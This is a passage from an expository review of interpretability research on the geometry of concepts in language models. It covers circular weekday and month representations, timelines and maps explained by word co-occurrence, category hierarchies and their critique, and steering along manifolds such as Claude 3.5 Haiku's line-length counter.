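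Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times. They found the same kind of shift, but of at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The model represented clock time, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

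They also collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. The hidden states at that last word formed seven clusters, with almost nothing between them. The weekday "circle" is therefore better described as seven separate points in calendar order.

The shape can also depend on the question. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared candidate shapes. For each shape, they found the linear projection that best matched the distances it predicts, then tested the match on new examples. Their prompts described three people doing something on different dates. When the question was who did it first, a circle fitted best in the three main models. When the question was who did it in a given season, separate clusters fitted best. The scores of rival shapes were often close,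 so identifying the best fit required repeated tests. Adding noise to the directions that held the shape made the answers worse, while equal noise in random directions had little effect.

### A table of which words occur together

Karkada and colleagues propose a common explanation for circles, curves and maps, beginning with static word embeddings. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words in a text consists of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall frequency of word i. If words occurred independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The co-occurrence matrix M records the departure from this value for every pair:

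Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)] ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

Training a static embedding with word2vec, the family of methods that includes the skip-gram model, approximately amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products match this table:

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ

There are tens of thousands of words but only a few hundred dimensions, so the match can't be exact. The best compromise keeps the table's leading eigenmodes. An eigenmode φ gives each word a number, in such a way that multiplying by the table changes only the overall size of the pattern:

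Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ φ(j) = λ φ(i)

The eigenvalue λ measures the pattern's strength. Each mode becomes one direction of the embedding, and word i's coordinate along it is √|λ| φ(i). The embeddings therefore vary most along the directions that correspond to the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table.

### How a symmetry produces a circle

For most tables, only a computer can find the eigenmodes. Karkada and colleagues find them by hand by assuming that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, so that March and May have the same entry as September and November. This is called translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged. In Wikipedia, the entries for months and years roughly follow this rule and fall off about exponentially as the two months or years get further apart.

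Take n words evenly spaced around a cycle, and let C(m) be the entry for words that are m steps apart. We can test whether a wave that goes round the cycle k times, φ(j) = cos(2πkj/n), is an eigenmode. For word i, the sum is:

Σₘ C(m) cos(2πk(i + m)/n) = [Σₘ C(m) cos(2πkm/n)] × cos(2πki/n)

This follows from the formula for the cosine of a sum. The formula also produces sine terms, but these cancel because C is the same for m steps forwards and m steps back. The result is the original wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on i, so the wave is an eigenmode and the number in square brackets is its eigenvalue.

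A sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so word i has coordinates proportional to cos(2πki/n) and sin(2πki/n), which place it on a circle.

Four seasons are enough to do the whole calculation. Give each season an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season. Going round the year from any season, the entries are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. The eigenvalues are:

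- 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 for the constant pattern, which has the same value in every season
- 1 + 0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8 for the cosine that goes round once a year
- 0.8 again for the matching sine
- 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 for the pattern that alternates in sign from season to season

The constant pattern moves all four seasons by the same amount, so principal component analysis removes it by subtracting the mean. The equal pair is the strongest remaining, and it places winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), all at the same distance from the centre. With twelve months, the same pair of waves gives twelve points evenly spaced around a circle.

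The last pattern adds a third coordinate of 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, so the loop bends up and down as it goes round. Modell and colleagues saw a similar shape when they plotted Mistral's months in three dimensions.

### Why a timeline bends

Years lie on an open curve. They don't form a cycle, since 1700 and 2020 are far apart, and their similarities rule out a straight line. Suppose the similarities among three successive centuries are again 1 for a century with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for the first and third. If the vectors reproduce these numbers exactly, the squared distance between two centuries is 2 minus twice their similarity. Neighbours are then 1 apart, and the first and third are √1.6, or about 1.26, apart. On a straight line the first and third would be 2 apart, so the three points must form an arch.

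Longer timelines bend in more dimensions. As the gap between two years grows, their similarity drops quickly at first and then flattens out, so years that are far apart in time are all nearly the same distance from one another. A two-dimensional arch can't fit that many nearly equal distances. The curve is again made up of waves. The slowest rises from one end of the timeline to the other, the next separates the middle from both ends, and faster waves add smaller ripples. Because the years at each end have neighbours on only one side, a whole number of waves doesn't fit exactly, and the curve stays open.

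Word vectors from Wikipedia follow these predicted curves closely, except for kinks around the two world wars. The kinks appear because so many articles discuss the war years, as expected if text statistics produce the shape.

A linear probe can read the year from such a curve because it only needs one straight axis along which the points fall in the right order. The slowest wave comes close to providing one. By adding the faster waves in suitable proportions, the probe can approximate the year more closely, just as a Fourier series builds a straight ramp out of sine waves. Karkada and colleagues show that the squared error of the best probe shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of principal components available to it. Halving the squared error therefore takes twice as many components for a timeline but four times as many for a map.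 This fits an earlier result from Gurnee and Tegmark, whose probes needed only a few components to put places and dates in roughly the right order, but many more to get the exact values right.

### From word vectors to language models

The mathematics covers only static word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues also compared its predictions with hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. As predicted, the months formed a circle and the years a curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers had to skip Gemma's strongest pattern because it mostly separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the others. The next strongest patterns varied slowly from one side of the country to the other, like those of a model in which co-occurrence depends only on distance.

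A fixed table has only one vector for "May", which is both a month and a common verb. That vector distorts the circle, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the principal components. In Gemma, which uses context, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves a similar result for many other symmetries, including those of a sphere, and uses it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) does the same for hierarchies. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average effect of attention over a corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence,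 which may explain why counts of word pairs still matter after many layers.

But statistics can't be the whole explanation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found wave-like patterns for numbers in all the models it compared, but only some models arranged the numbers so that a linear classifier could separate them. Whether a model did so depended on its data, architecture, tokenizer and training method. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial data with circular, spherical and figure-of-eight patterns. Linear and nonlinear autoencoders arranged the features similarly when the autoencoders had two or three dimensions, but differently when they had more. Since transformers are nonlinear and have thousands of dimensions, a theory of linear compression may fail for some of their features.

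### A map from word vectors alone

Reading a map from a language model is weak evidence that it models the world if word counts can also produce a map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested whether they can by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with static word embeddings. Barenholtz represented each place or person as the average of the vectors for the words in the name, without a neural network processing the name. On the same places and historical figures, with the same training and test split, these averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50–0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42–0.57.

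Such a map could come from associations between place names and other words. The vectors for eastern places were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western places were closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue", which refer to American universities. A probe can estimate longitude by adding up thousands of these hints, even though no single word gives it.

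Word averages have an obvious handicap, because they can't distinguish two places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and the articles linked with it. For the places and figures that have such a vector, the results were:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error | R², year of death | Typical error |
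|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| One fixed vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and do about as well as Llama on year of death. But the comparison favours them, because they come from the same encyclopedia as the place names and each is already tied to the right place or person, which a transformer has to work out from the name. R² also doesn't reflect a difference in precision on places, where Llama's typical error is less than a third as large.

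In Llama-2-7B, the last token's embedding at layer 0, before any attention, gave an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, about the same as the static word vectors. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in a name hardly raised these scores. The rise to 0.88 therefore comes from processing in the layers and not just from combining the pieces of a name.

### Countries or coordinates?

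Much of what the layers add seems to be information about which country a place is in. Guessing the average position of each place's true country would give an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of the models achieved. Barenholtz also checked how well the probes ordered places within the same country. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.06 for GloVe, so Llama's probe captures some information about where in a country a place lies, but not much.

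A probe trained on the whole world may understate this information, because most of its score comes from getting the country right. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's hidden states that a linear map could predict from the country, R² fell to about 0.01. But a new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing the part shared with static vectors lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Country membership therefore explains most of the world map, but the hidden states also contain some finer geographic information that static vectors do not account for.

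The hardest test left whole continents out of the probes' training data. Probes on every representation, including Llama-2-7B's, then did worse than guessing the average position. This counts against the idea that the model has a global map with simple coordinates, but it doesn't rule out a map of a different shape. If longitude runs along a curve, a linear probe trained on Europe, Asia, Africa and Oceania won't necessarily continue it correctly across the Americas. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signs that one model may represent longitude as a loop.

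When a whole period was missing, Llama-2-7B kept an R² of 0.19 for years of death and Pythia-2.8B kept 0.11, while the static vectors fell below zero. This small advantage is the kind one would expect if the models had learned something closer to a timeline.

Answers to geography questions show a similar split between coarse and fine knowledge. *GPSBench* (2026) found that models did well at identifying countries from coordinates, but all of them scored below 25% for cities. Given a city and one of its coordinates, the models found the other coordinate to within 0.1 degrees in 8.3% of cases on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 12.4%. These scores are from early 2026, and newer models may do better. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model's hidden states lack the information.

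### The circle survives without month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the geometry of static embeddings only records which words sit side by side by erasing from the table all information about pairs of months. They set Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for each pair, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts, though they describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the original entries.

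The information came from other words. "December" and "January" both occur often near "ski", and "July" and "August" near "beach". To match these entries with a limited number of dimensions, the embedding has to give December and January similar vectors, whatever the table contains for the two months together. With as many dimensions as words, the embedding could reproduce the erased entries exactly, and the circle would disappear.

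Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text without appearing in it directly. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a favourite time tᵢ and becomes more or less common as the year goes on:

P(i | t) = Pᵢ [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at 0 and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives:

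Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

K(tᵢ − tⱼ) is the average of g(t − tᵢ) g(t − tⱼ) over the year, so it depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. The translation symmetry that the researchers first assumed therefore follows from the model.

For example, suppose winter words are 80% more common than average in winter, 80% less common in summer, and average in spring and autumn. For two winter words, K is (0.64 + 0 + 0.64 + 0)/4, or 0.32, so they occur together 32% more often than chance. Summer words follow the opposite pattern, so a winter word and a summer word occur together 32% less often than chance. This applies to every pair of words with these seasonal patterns, including words that aren't calendar terms.

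The strength of the seasonal pattern therefore grows with the number of seasonal words. Erasing the month pairs changes only 144 entries, too few to disturb the leading eigenmodes in a large vocabulary. In a smaller test, ten strongly seasonal words together with the twelve months were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen", which have no season, were not enough.

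This result weakens the contrast between "mere statistics" and knowledge of the world. The embedding used evidence about the seasons, a real feature of the world, to recover relations between months that were missing from its data. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, similarly argues that the cycle of the year leaves traces in text, and that a model trained to capture these traces efficiently ends up with the same shape. But the robustness result comes from static embeddings, which can't calculate a date or plan a route. It shows that a system can learn the structure of the year from indirect evidence, but not that the system can reason with that structure.

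### Tests that could separate a map from associations

A high probe score could mean either that the hidden state contains a position the model can use in different calculations, or that it contains a rich set of associations from which a probe can work out the position. Barenholtz proposes that researchers also run every such probe on static embeddings, then ask whether the language model's advantage is just better sorting or a different kind of structure.

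The most informative examples would be those in which word associations and the stated facts imply different locations. Prompts could describe an invented town as 100, 300 or 500 kilometres north or south of Lyon. These prompts differ by only a word or two, so their averaged word vectors would be almost the same. If a probe trained on real cities shifted its estimate of the town's location by the right amount in each direction, the result would be hard to explain by word associations.

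Interventions could go further and test whether a model uses coordinates. If it does, moving a city's hidden state eastwards should change its answers about the time zone, the nearest large city and the direction of a flight in ways that agree with each other. If only its answer about the country changed, the model would be relying on a category. Researchers should also run these tests on current models, because the largest one in Barenholtz's comparison has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023.

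## How categories and their members are arranged

Many nouns are easier to describe by category than by order, like months, or by position, like cities. A dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal, and an animal is an organism. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out how a model would have to arrange such categories if each had its own direction. Their account covers only the final hidden state and the word vectors in the unembedding table.

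### Choosing a measure of angle

Because a model's predictions don't fix the distances between its word vectors, as explained earlier, Park and colleagues can put word vectors and hidden states into one convenient set of coordinates. With γ for a word's vector in the unembedding table and λ for the final hidden state, the new vectors are:

g = A(γ − γ₀)

ℓ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ λ

The probabilities stay the same for any invertible matrix A and any origin γ₀, because the two matrices cancel in the dot product and γ₀ shifts every word's score by the same amount. Using ordinary distance means leaving A out, which is one of infinitely many choices.

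An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. The researchers use the "causal inner product" from the 2023 study by Park and colleagues, under which independent concepts are at right angles. To estimate it, the researchers "whiten" the word vectors, which means subtracting the average vector and rescaling until the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, whitening divides the first by 10 and leaves the second unchanged.

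*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers some practical support for this choice. It reports that a sparse autoencoder found no meaningful features in the unembedding table without whitening.

### Concepts with a length

Adding the direction for "animal" to a hidden state should make animal words more likely. Park and colleagues also require that it doesn't favour one animal over another. If it raised "cat" more than "dog", it would be a mixture of "animal" and "cat". The change in a word's score is the dot product of the added vector with the word's vector, so every animal word must have the same dot product with the direction. With a suitable origin, all other words have a dot product of 0:

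u · g(word) = b for animal words, and 0 for all others

Here u is the direction for "animal", scaled to length 1. Park and colleagues then give the concept vector the length b. Subtracting one concept from another only makes sense if both have lengths. The difference "bird minus mammal", for example, is a vector that makes birds more likely relative to mammals.

The step from "animal" to "mammal" changes the odds of mammals against other animals. Adding "animal" must leave those odds alone, so the two vectors have to be at right angles:

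animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

Suppose the vectors are:

- animal: (2, 0, 0)
- mammal: (2, 1, 0)
- bird: (2, −0.5, 0.87)
- fish: (2, −0.5, −0.87)

The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with (2, 0, 0) is 0. If "dog" has the same vector as mammal and "sparrow" the same as bird, adding (1, 0, 0) to the hidden state raises both scores by 2 and doesn't change the odds between them. Adding bird minus mammal, (0, −1.5, 0.87), raises "sparrow" by 1.5 and lowers "dog" by 1.5. Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.7 because they share the animal component. (The example illustrates only the angles. It breaks the rule that "dog" should have a dot product of 0 with "bird".)

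In the last two coordinates, mammal, bird and fish are the corners of a triangle. A triangle is a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners. Four categories would form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues prove that sibling categories form a simplex if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If the three lay on a line in the order mammal, bird, fish, any shift that favoured fish over birds would also favour birds over mammals. In the triangle, adding (0, 1, 0) raises the scores of mammal words by 1 and lowers those of bird and fish words by 0.5, so the odds between bird and fish words stay the same.

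### Tests on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. Park and colleagues used the 593 noun and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B and got similar results.

The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and measured where the other 30% fell along it. In theory, members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out members averaged close to 1, and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members scored about 0. A category's vector therefore captures something its members share, including members not used to estimate it.

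The cosine between a parent and the step to its child was also close to 0, as predicted. Without whitening, it was not. The researchers then calculated how adding the difference between two categories would change the log odds between pairs of words:

| Vector added | Change in its own contrast | Change in a contrast below it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 | Mammal to reptile: −0.1 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 | Crystal to food: 0.4 |
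| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 | Athlete to player: −0.2 |

A change of 5.1 multiplies the odds by about 170, while the average odds between mammals and reptiles barely change. Individual pairs of mammal and reptile words varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to triple the odds or cut them to a third. These numbers depend only on the word vectors, not on the context, and the researchers used the same words to estimate the categories, so the numbers are weaker evidence than results from changing a hidden state during a run would be.

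### Would made-up categories pass the same tests?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, reports the same right angles and simplices for categories made of about 100 unrelated objects each. The same geometry also appeared when the critics replaced Gemma's unembedding table with random numbers. The version of the critique published at ICLR 2025 calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

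The critics' explanation starts with a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular. Now call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a "lant", a kind of blegg. If a category's vector is the average of its members, blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and lant is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The right angle follows from lants being a subset of bleggs, although both categories are meaningless. (The critique adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but the argument works with the average.)

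Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be perpendicular. But the cosine between random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B, so even made-up categories should have nearly perpendicular vectors. Simplices are even easier to get, since any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, which is a simplex.

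The published version of Park and colleagues' study includes two controls for this problem. The first replaces each category's parent with a random category, which moves the cosine far from 0. Lee and colleagues argue that this contrast is largely trivial because random vectors are nearly perpendicular. If a child c and a random parent r are perpendicular and both have length 1, then r · (c − r) is −1 and c − r has length √2, so the cosine is about −0.71.

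The second control is better. Park and colleagues accept that right angles can arise simply because the child's words are a subset of the parent's, and they found right angles with shuffled word vectors too. They then estimated parent and child from separate random samples of 70% of their words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This makes sense if the real vectors for mammals share a component, because two different samples of mammals then give similar estimates.

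The critics also found that words for joy were spread around 0 on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposites to have negative values. Park and colleagues replied that some contexts should make both kinds of word more likely, so the two needn't point in opposite directions. The reply is consistent with their definition, but it means their measure doesn't always match the everyday idea of opposites.

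There is good evidence that members of a category share a direction. The right angles and simplices add little to that evidence, because meaningless categories can have them too.

### Categories from word counts

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* explains the arrangement with the same co-occurrence table that produces the circle of months. It assumes that the farther apart two words are in WordNet's tree, the less often they occur together.

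For example, take "daisy" and "oak" on the plant branch and "owl" and "trout" on the animal branch. Let the table's entry be 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for the other word on its branch and 0.2 for words on the other branch. The table's eigenmodes, in the order daisy, oak, owl, trout, are:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9
- (1, 1, −1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1
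- (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), each with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

After the constant pattern, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the weaker ones separate the words within each branch. The study proves that this order, from broad splits to fine ones, holds in any tree that keeps dividing in two, with the category words included. The proof relies mainly on symmetry. If a pattern is positive on one branch and negative on its sibling, any word outside both is equally far from each, so the two branches' contributions to that word cancel.

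In the text the researchers used, co-occurrence did fall with distance. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve dropped by about 71% with each step. The researchers then sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and measured how much the strongest patterns in the real vectors overlapped with the predicted ones. They overlapped much more than they did for shuffled words, both in static embeddings and in Gemma 2B's unembedding table, with or without whitening.

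They also applied Park and colleagues' test, including the separate 70% samples, to vectors built only from the fitted curve. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent. A model can therefore produce this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies. However, the tests don't cover how context determines a word's meaning, because the researchers left out words with several meanings and an unembedding table has only one vector per token.

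### Soft, beautiful and good

People also group words by connotation. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares these associations in people and models. It uses a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale.

Researchers averaged the hidden states from four prompts about each word, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. To build an axis for each of 32 scales, they averaged the differences between the hidden states for ten pairs of opposites. Words' positions along these axes correlated with human ratings on every scale, with correlations from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

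The axes were far from perpendicular. Their first three principal components accounted for more than 45% of their variation in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% for 32 perpendicular axes of equal length. The space these three components span closely matched the one from the survey. Psychologists have long found that three dimensions, roughly good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive, account for most of the variation in such ratings. Only the good–bad dimension matched a single component in the models.

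Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether the angles affect the models' answers. They took the axis for one scale, set its length to a third of the hidden state's, and added it to the hidden states at the word being rated. They then asked the model to rate the word on a different scale. Moving "piano" towards "beautiful", for instance, could make the model more likely to call it soft. If the two axes have a cosine of 0.4, this also moves the word along the second axis by 0.33 × 0.4, or about 13% of the hidden state's length. The changes in ratings on the second scale followed the cosines, though they were much smaller in the 70B model, which also responded less to steering overall.

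These results don't contradict the right angles Park and colleagues found, because they were measured with ordinary cosines in earlier layers. But they do show that it can be hard to adjust one property on its own. Changing either beauty or softness in the model also changes the other, even though the two can vary independently in the world.

### What categories leave out

A vector for "bird" represents what birds have in common. In Park and colleagues' ideal version, every bird has exactly the same dot product with this vector, so the vector can't distinguish penguins, which don't fly, from sparrows, which do. Similarly, a vector for "city" doesn't identify which city is the capital of France. The model has to encode exceptions and individual facts in other directions, or retrieve them from its weights when it processes the name of the bird or city.

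Representations can also be close because they share a topic rather than a category. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that sparse autoencoder directions that tend to be active together also lie near each other, far more than expected by chance. The representations of "surgeon" and "scalpel" could be close for this reason, though one is a person and the other a tool.

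Mathematics is a useful test because its categories have exact definitions. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built a vector for each of 201 mathematical concepts by averaging hidden states at the ends of texts about that concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. Concepts with closely related definitions had similar vectors, but simple word statistics reproduced this pattern.

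The vectors also didn't show which concept included the other. Abelian groups are one kind of group, for example, so a text about abelian groups should match the vector for "group" better than a text about groups matches the vector for "abelian group". Across 520 such pairs and four models, this was true only 54–57% of the time at the layer Gangloff reports in most detail, which is not clearly better than chance.

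The models did represent the information missing from the original category vectors, which failed because of how they were built. Gangloff trained a probe on statements such as "x is an abelian group" and tested it on near misses, where x is a group but not an abelian one. Given a true statement and a near miss, the probe ranked the true one higher about 85% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in a 32-billion-parameter one, even for categories missing from its training data. A different kind of category vector, built from hidden states at the object's name in questions about membership, also separated members from non-members fairly well.

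In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, researchers learned a linear map from the hidden state of a member, such as Tokyo, to that of its parent, Japan, and used the map's inverse to find a direction for each parent. For places, they trained the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on Asia and Africa. Across places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, the directions identified the right parent 75% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping one parent's direction for another's made the model favour the new parent in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length.

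For dolphins, the directions gave the right narrow category, cetaceans, but the wrong broad one, fish. The researchers had kept only relations that the model got right in multiple-choice questions, so the model could probably have answered "mammal".

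## Moving a hidden state along a curve to test what it does

Researchers can test whether a model uses a curve in its hidden states by moving a hidden state to another point on the curve. If the output changes to match the new position, the model uses the information at that point. Researchers can then repeat the move along a straight line between the same two endpoints to test whether staying on the curve matters.

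### A car on a hill

Goodfire demonstrates the method on a small image model, not a language model. The model learned from mountain car, a simple simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. From one image and an action, such as accelerating left or right, it predicts the next image. Its first part, the encoder, turns each image into a vector. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, give the details. They averaged the vectors for each position of the car and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved from one position, A, to another, B, along two paths:

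straight line: h(t) = (1 − t) h_A + t h_B

curve: h(t) = s((1 − t) u_A + t u_B)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, u_A and u_B are the two positions measured along the curve, and s maps a position to a vector.

Along the curve, the predicted images showed the car climbing the hill smoothly. Along the straight line, the car was blurred or hard to place, then jumped to its destination. Some straight lines crossed the curve at an unrelated position, and the car jumped to that position instead. The model therefore uses the vector to place the car, and points off the curve don't reliably represent any position.

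The images are the best evidence for this. Wurgaft and colleagues also report that the curve closely matches the model's probabilities for each position, but the match is partly a result of how they calculated those probabilities, which was from the distances between the same vectors and averages.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

The same researchers repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the hidden states in layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer and fitted a curve through the averages. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from the hidden state of any day.

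Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. To put a number on this, the researchers compared the output probabilities p at each point with the closest ones, q, on a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs:

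d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

The distance is 0 for identical probabilities and about 0.11 between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Added up along the path, the distances were:

| Concept | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, searching for hidden states that would make the output pass smoothly from one day to the next. They gave the search no information about the order of the hidden states, but limited it to part of the subspace where they had fitted the curve. The paths it found followed the curve much better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

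Two facts make these results less surprising. The curve passes through the average hidden states for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect those answers along the way. Layer 28 is also close to the output, where hidden states already largely encode the answer. The curve matters for the values in between, but both paths end at the same hidden state, so someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday can use either.

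### Counting the characters in a line

Code, emails and scanned books often have lines of a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict when the next word won't fit, although the tokens don't include a count of the characters already on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

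The average hidden states in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who used only that probe might conclude that the counts lie on a straight line.

A straight line would be a poor way for the model to represent the counts. If their vectors grew by equal steps in one direction, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the rescaling before each layer would squeeze the high counts together. The model would also have more difficulty comparing the current count, i, with the line width, k, which it encodes at the line breaks. Attention compares two vectors with a dot product, so if each vector held a single number, the result would be i × k, which does not peak when the line is nearly full.

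A circle solves this problem. Suppose count i lies at an angle of iα and width k at an angle of kα. If an attention head turns the count by a further εα, the dot product becomes:

cos((i + ε − k)α)

This is highest when i = k − ε. With an ε of 5, the head responds most strongly after 45 characters of a 50-character line, or after 75 of an 80-character one. The real curve is more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something similar, rotating the curve of counts until it lines up with the curve of widths at a small offset. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets distinguish the two cases.

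Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. Deleting the curve's main dimensions in an early layer had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second test, a line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for 42 characters and added the average for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line. Changing the hidden state only in the curve's six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

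The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to disrupt the model's prediction of a line break by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in lists of code changes. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

This may explain a result from the Jacobian lens experiments, in which swapping the directions for number words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't move the line break. If Sonnet counts the way Haiku does, it represents the line width on a curve separate from those directions. Other models may be worse at predicting line breaks, and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone doesn't determine how well an open model predicts them.

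### Estimating an average from a list

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The hidden states for means from 300 to 700 lay on one curve, and those for different standard deviations lay on another.

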